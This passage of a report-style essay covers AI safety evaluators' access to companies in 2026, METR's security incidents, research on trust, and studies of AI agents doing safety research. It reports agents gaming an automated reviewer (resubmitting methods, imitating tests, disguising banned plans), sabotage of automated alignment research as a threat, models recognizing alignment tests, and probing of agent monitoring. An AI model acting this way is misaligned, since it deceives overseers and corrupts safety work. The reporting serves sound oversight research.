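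In these cases, the evaluators who learned more about how a company works could publish a smaller share of what they learned. This is a natural trade, since a company has more to lose from a description of its research methods or security gaps than from a test score. Readers may therefore learn little from the phrase "unprecedented access" about how much of the evidence they will be able to check.

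### Employees who talk to outsiders

In the weeks before it signed its agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. The company said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio.

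The public record doesn't show who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. Without clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, a message that helps an investigation could also break the company's information policy. An employee considering speaking up can't tell which account is true any better than an outsider can, so she has reason to be careful either way. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties.

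A small drop in each employee's willingness to speak can greatly reduce the chance that an evaluator hears about a problem. As an invented example, suppose ten employees know about a problem and each independently has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If fear lowers each person's chance to 2%, the total falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Even an evaluator with excellent access to documents should therefore care whether staff are afraid to speak.

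OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also lets OpenAI select which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

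The rule on confirmation is partly reasonable, because employees can misunderstand what another team is doing and a company can't easily answer an anonymous claim about a meeting. The requirement to involve OpenAI is harder to defend, because the employees with the most useful information may be the ones who don't want their managers to know they are talking.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

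Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. That instruction is a better starting point, but staff will probably learn more from how the company treats the first employee whose disclosure embarrasses it.

### METR's friends and funders

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some also object to its links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI risk. Critics also point out that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee left to work at METR.

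METR says that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. It does accept free use of models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to METR's *Featured Research*. An evaluator can hardly test a model without access to it, so this is much less worrying than a salary would be. But if a company stopped providing free access, METR would have to replace a good deal of computing.

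The critics seem to worry both that friends at Anthropic might make METR too gentle with the company and that people who already fear AI might be too ready to find danger. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. It objected, among other things, to the size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. An evaluator that was too gentle with Anthropic would be very unlikely to publish such a review. But a critic with the second worry could answer that METR again found more reason for concern than the company had, as he would expect.

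More evaluators with different backgrounds would help with both worries, and this is one of five conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter:

- Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control, no other significant business with AI companies, and no payment that depends on their findings.
- Companies should embed several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree.
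- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak to company boards without a filter, and redaction should have a time limit and narrow grounds.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, for instance with lawsuits, and evaluators should have funding that survives a quarrel.
- Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including one-to-one conversations with staff.

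Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed the letter. So did people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who would benefit if companies adopted its proposal but also know from experience which terms cause trouble.

METR's October agreement comes fairly close to the letter's conditions, apart from the withheld architecture. Apollo's falls well short on access to staff. Accenture's role fits poorly with the first condition, since Anthropic will pay it directly and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic announced that arrangement on the day the letter appeared. It said that pooled or government money should fund such work in the long term. That would be better, but no such fund existed when Anthropic needed an evaluator.

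Some White House officials and AI executives also see the existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies. The alternatives have other weaknesses. Booz Allen, a large contractor that already tests AI systems for its clients, has fewer past ties to the AI laboratories than METR but more commercial business to protect. People who have worked in frontier AI will probably know one another for some years yet, and an evaluator with no contacts in the field may not know what to look for.

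### Before the first secret

A company that lets outsiders see its unreleased models also risks exposing those models to anyone who breaks into the outsiders' systems. In late August 2026, two weeks before Amodei's pledge, METR published an account of two security incidents. The account helps show what an evaluator needs before a company can safely trust it.

METR sorts company data into four classes:

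| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Published | Results already on its website |
| Generic model access | Unpublished tests of public models, and keys for using those models |
| Sensitive model access | Outputs of private models, hidden reasoning, and keys for models without their usual safeguards |
| Highly sensitive | Architecture, training methods, release dates and internal incidents |

Researchers can work quite freely with the first two classes. METR keeps the other two behind information barriers, so people see only what their project requires. It has also obtained a SOC 2 Type I report, in which an outside auditor checks whether an organization's security controls are suitably designed on a given date.

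In March 2026, an attacker stole METR's key from an AI agent run by a researcher who had no access to the sensitive classes. The researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page written largely by AI. A fault in the program switched off the login without warning, and the agent handed over the key when the attacker asked for it. METR was slow to notice the heavy use that followed because its own tests often produce huge bursts of activity and strange errors. It also received no bill, because the credits were free.

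The information barriers limited the damage, because the stolen key worked only for public models. They were less reliable in May, when attackers were systematically probing METR's public systems. METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished results, and some sensitive model data had got into that database by mistake. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had touched the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

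By the end of July, METR had hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones, and set up alerts for unusual spending and use of keys. It had also paid its security consultants to do more testing and was planning to hire a full-time security engineer. None of this involves evaluating AI, but a new evaluator would need most of it before an AI company could responsibly hand over an unreleased model, and a team of four would struggle to do it alone.

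AI companies worry that evaluators will take what they have learned to a competitor. Good systems don't remove this risk, because it can happen without anyone copying a file. Contracts can forbid it, and Anthropic's agreement binds METR's team, but evaluators will still remember good ideas when they start their next project.

### Is trust easier to lose than to win?

The usual source for the claim that trust is slow to win and quick to lose is Paul Slovic's *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993). Slovic, a psychologist, gave 103 university students a list of 45 invented news events about a large nuclear power plant in their community. The students said whether each event would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management, and rated the strength of the effect from 1 to 7.

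Bad news affected trust much more than good news did. Slovic suggested several reasons. An accident is a definite event that people notice, while good management mostly consists of accidents that don't happen. People tend to find sources of bad news more credible, and someone who distrusts an institution avoids the contact that might change her mind. The only favourable event that raised trust substantially was the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down.

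The study supports only part of the proverb. The students judged imaginary events in one sitting, so their ratings measure how strong an effect they expected, not how long it takes to gain or lose trust. They were also judging an industry that many Americans already distrusted after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

Later researchers pursued that second point. Cvetkovich and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that people who already trusted the managers of a hazard interpreted new information more favourably than people who did not. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that bad news again had more effect than good news overall. But people with clear views for or against the technology mostly interpreted events to fit those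 views, while people in the middle reacted more strongly to bad news. Established trust and established distrust may therefore both be harder to change than Slovic's results suggest.

Relations between AI companies and evaluators in 2026 fit the later studies better. METR disclosed its security failures on 31 August, and Anthropic announced employee-level access for METR's researchers 45 days later. One case proves little, especially as METR had told the affected company about the stolen key during its response and had shown several companies its account before publishing it. Still, a company that has worked with an evaluator for years can judge a mistake against everything else it knows about that evaluator, while a newspaper reader may know nothing about METR except the theft.

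If Balesni is right, three dismissals were enough to frighten OpenAI staff who had presumably been willing to talk before.

In 2026, no evaluator gained power comparable to that of Slovic's advisory board. METR can publish its findings and object to redactions, but the agreements don't allow it to stop a training run. The students' answers suggest that the public might be more impressed by an evaluator with that power, though a company would probably be slower to let one in.

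### What two months could achieve

In the 65 days after Amodei's pledge, companies and evaluators agreed on desks, laptops, a tier system, limits on redaction and the right to complain publicly about redactions. Lawyers can draft such terms quickly when both sides want an agreement, and OpenAI had a strong reason to want one after its incidents over the summer.

METR's part in this built on much older work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement that METR had tried out informal pre-release tests with Anthropic and OpenAI but had no formal arrangements for access. By October 2025, Anthropic was giving METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR's *Updates* lists three more reviews or tests of Anthropic by May 2026. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks looking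 for ways around Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents. By the time of the pledge, Anthropic had seen how METR handled confidential material and public disagreements with the company.

Even under intense pressure, it took METR about a year from that first review, and several years from the informal tests, to get employee-level access. An evaluator that began after the Hugging Face attack could not have built the same record by October, whatever its budget. It might have got a narrower role, as Accenture did six days after the pledge. But Accenture is a huge firm with a reputation and money to lose if it leaks a secret, and Anthropic is paying it.

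SecureBio's case will be a useful test of how an evaluator moves to a higher tier of access. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still in the lowest tier. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights when the review is finished. Other small evaluators will be able to see whether a critical review helps or hurts an evaluator's chances of moving up.

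## AI systems as substitutes for trained researchers

A safety organization that can't find researchers might one day pay to use AI models instead. An applicant to MATS takes about thirteen months to gain nine months of supervised research experience, whereas anyone who can pay for it can start a hundred copies of an AI model in an afternoon. If those copies can do safety research, organizations could buy enough computing power in days to match what training takes years to produce, and much of the skill that fellowships teach would lose its value. A funder who believed this would spend less on training and save the money for computing power.

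In the summer of 2026, two research teams reported the results of having Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, do research on its own. The agents made progress on all ten of one team's tasks but failed at both of the other team's.

### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents that look for ways to train misbehaviour out of a model. Chen and Kirchner worked at Anthropic, Chen through its fellowship programme. The team chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, they picked a small, freely available model to improve.

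Four agents first surveyed the published research on a failure. Five others then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped making progress. In each round, an agent would:

1. Read the survey and the results so far, and choose a training method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method, before seeing any result.
3. Submit its code to another copy of Claude, which rejected code that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.
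4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and send it to a separate program for scoring.
5. Post the score on a forum that all five agents could read.

The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that improves from 60% to 70% on a test has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. A method that closes half the gap on two tests but only 2% of it on a third has a geometric mean of 0.17, compared with an ordinary average of 0.34, so an agent gains little by improving on one test and neglecting another. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

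For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up when an automated auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour in conversation. But the failures did not disappear. In two sycophancy runs that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

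To compare the agents with people, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average.

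Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw how their ideas scored and so couldn't improve them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. Researchers who could have run their own experiments would presumably have noticed this and tried something else.

The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates it. If 150 equally good methods differed only by random error, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average, compared with about one standard deviation for the best of four human ideas per failure. Chen and colleagues instead see the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

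Even so, agents cost much less than human researchers. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the graphics processors.

Thirty runs that started from a human idea performed about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents still used human research, since all of them read the survey. In the sycophancy runs, 98% of their methods built on one published approach. Removing the survey lowered performance by nearly nine percentage points, and removing the shared forum lowered it by about six, though each figure comes from a single pair of runs. The agents seem to have needed written knowledge and something like a professional network.

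The team also had a weaker model train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on alignment. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% is impressive for 60 hours of work, but the score covers only the ten chosen failures, and Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that same kind of score.

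### Two questions without a score

Research often begins before anyone knows how to score the answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what was expected.

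An agent running Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each of two questions, with $3,000 of model use and separate funds for experiments. The original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, with little human help beyond access details and a repair to the agent software. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions, and nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own.

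The agents went wrong after the first experiments. In the persona study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within about ten hours, based on small tests with invented or hand-picked data. AI reviewers then pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, although each had more than half its model budget left at the end.

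Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. Some of the lead researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, so the result probably does not depend on one model or one set of software, though newer models may do better.

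Both teams used Opus 4.8, so the kind of task probably explains much of the difference. Chen's agents learned after every round whether they had made progress, while Kirgis's agents had to judge that for themselves and did so badly. In safety research, someone first has to notice a new kind of misbehaviour, decide why it matters and find a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues accept that their agents have nothing to improve without a test.

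### Twice the pace at Anthropic

AI can also speed up research without replacing the researchers. In its 5 November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing most of its strongest evidence.

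The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many test scores. Anthropic's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of doing the analysis gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4.

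METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current speed-up in AI progress. It guesses that AI accounts for around 80% of the speed-up, mostly by assisting researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work and has little confidence in that conclusion.

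In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model gave much higher figures, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a person's speedup can differ from the company's. In a hypothetical project where half the time is spent waiting for training runs, making people 12 times as fast at the other half would make the whole project only about 1.85 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)).

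Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output under every economic model he tried, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

All these figures describe work on making models more capable. Safety work with clear scores would probably speed up too, but Chen and colleagues worry that other safety work could fall behind. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers can run far fewer experiments of that length.

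### Training for a moving target

The faster models improve, the further they will have advanced by the time anything with a fixed build time is ready. The table applies METR's central estimate, and the two values that would not have surprised METR, to three examples. It assumes that usefulness depends only on how far models have advanced.

| Pace of progress | Old-pace progress during a 13-month training route | Yearly loss for a skill that used to lose 20% | Life of a test that used to last 16 months |
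|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 13 months | 20% | 16 months |
| 1.3 times | 17 months | 25% | 12 months |
| 2 times | 26 months | 36% | 8 months |
| 3 times | 39 months | 49% | 5 months |

If the pace of AI progress doubles, models will have made 26 months of progress at the old pace by the time a fellow finishes training. The table covers only obsolescence and leaves out forgetting, which doesn't speed up when models improve faster.

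A faster pace also means the work is needed sooner. This makes people who are already trained more valuable, even though some of their skills become outdated faster.

Outsiders may not know how fast AI development is moving when they plan. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with private data and concluded that the report understated the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

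### Will newcomers be overtaken?

Some people in AI safety think it is already getting late to enter the field. One guessed that about half of those who begin studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. He would already spend less on the earliest stages of recruitment.

One reply is that people in AI safety do most of their good outside research. They explain the risks to the public, advise governments and help companies and countries coordinate. Organizations also need managers and recruiters. The sceptic conceded that his argument applies much less to policy and communication, but pointed out that newcomers who can't contribute to research have less to offer a mentor, which limits their chances to learn.

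Others replied that newcomers learn faster with AI help and don't need five years of experience to be useful. The sceptic agreed that they don't need five years, but he thought that someone without a minimum understanding of AI safety would soon be managing a group of agents, a job another agent could do.

How much a newcomer can contribute depends on the time between becoming useful and being overtaken by AI. Suppose she needs 12 months to become useful and AI would overtake her after 30, which leaves her 18 months to contribute. If AI progress doubles in speed, AI overtakes her after 15 months, and she has only three. If AI tutoring also cuts her training to eight months, she has seven. In this invented example, faster training recovers only four of the 15 months lost.

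Even then, a researcher who runs experiments more slowly than an agent may not be fully overtaken, because she can still be useful if she notices that the agent is answering the wrong question. Kirgis's results suggest that agents lack this kind of judgement, but beginners often lack it too. Beginners usually acquire it by doing junior work, much of which is the engineering that agents now do well.

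Employers may save money by giving junior work to agents, while the field trains fewer of the people it will need to supervise those agents. Some early evidence of this comes from Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reported that the engineers often took questions to Claude instead of to colleagues, which left fewer opportunities for mentoring. Many also worried about losing their deeper coding skills.

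### What agents can supply

The six parts of capacity differ in how far AI labour can replace them.

| Part | What agents can do or speed up | What people still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Coding, experiments, and searching for methods when a score exists | Choosing questions and recognizing a good answer |
| Organizations | Engineering and data analysis, so a smaller staff can do more | Legal responsibility and decisions about what to stop |
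| Research tools | Software, and new tasks that follow a tested pattern | Designs for new kinds of evaluation |
| Written knowledge | Literature surveys and records of every experiment | Know-how that nobody has written down |
| Professional networks | Finding suitable people and their past work | A contact who will answer and vouch for someone |
| Institutional trust | Reading company records once they are available | Permission to see the records, and public credibility |

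Agents come closest to replacing trained people in well-defined experimental work. In much other research, they make experienced researchers more productive, which may make those researchers scarcer. Chen's agents produced 1,601 methods. Reading them at 20 minutes each would take one person about 530 hours, a third of a working year, and that person would have to know the subject well enough to spot subtle mistakes.

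Written knowledge may benefit the most from using AI agents as researchers. An agent wrote a paper on each of the 1,601 methods before seeing the result, so the records include the methods that failed. A future team trying to understand why a method works would have far more documentation than the engineers who had to remake Fogbank.

METR's November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had free access to Anthropic's models and used them mainly to analyse data. People still had to arrange that access and decide what the evidence meant, and more AI labour would not have shortened the negotiations over what METR could publish.

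Companies might eventually find it easier to trust AI agents than human evaluators with their secrets. A company could let an AI evaluator read confidential information and then delete that copy of the evaluator so that it couldn't take the information to a competitor, whereas a human evaluator would still remember it. But the public would find this arrangement harder to trust than the company would, especially if the company had built the evaluator.

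### AI systems checking AI systems

No one can read everything that a thousand agents produce, so other AI systems will do much of the checking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways automated safety research could fail. The agents could sabotage it. They could fail to find a solution, but everyone would at least know. Or the work could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, and developers would wrongly believe that the next model was safe.

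Alignment research can go wrong without any bad intent. Much of it consists of loosely defined tasks whose results are hard to check. A mistake in such a task can pass every review if the reviewers share the assumption behind it.

Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, 4% of errors get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses exactly the same errors, 20% still get past both. Real copies of an AI model would fall somewhere between 4% and 20%, because a model does not give the same answer every time.

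Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 to check agents running on the same model, and it confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4%). Most of those agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others wrote training data that imitated a test, or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the detected cases produced a method that the team reported. However, 2.4% is a minimum, and they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

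In the Kirgis study, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, which is somewhat better than a sceptic might expect. But it mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts firmly rejected, and one outside review tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the stricter reviewers would have recognized a good one. An inexpensive test would be to give them a mixture of good and bad papers that experts have already judged.

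Using an AI evaluator also doesn't solve the problem that recent models increasingly recognize alignment tests.

### Who owns the substitutes

A hundred agents working day and night for a year at $4 an hour each would cost about $3.5 million, around 5% of the commitments METR announced in August. This estimate excludes the cost of computing for experiments, and stronger models may cost more. Still, a well-funded evaluator could probably afford a lot of AI labour if companies were willing to sell it.

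AI companies decide who gets their best models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR learned of three recent, unreleased Anthropic models during its assessment. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Its own researchers could use such models while most outsiders had to work with older ones, so an evaluator may have weaker AI assistants than the company it is checking.

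An evaluator that relies on a company's models gives that company a new kind of influence. Anthropic can't reassign a researcher who works for METR, but if Claude does a large part of METR's analysis, Anthropic could slow METR down by limiting what Claude will do. Using models from several companies would reduce this risk and would also give the evaluator reviewers that miss different errors.

Limits on access can obstruct outside researchers unintentionally. Anthropic restricted what its Fable 5 model would do in frontier AI research, presumably as a safety measure. As a result, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and they were still trying to get access when they published.
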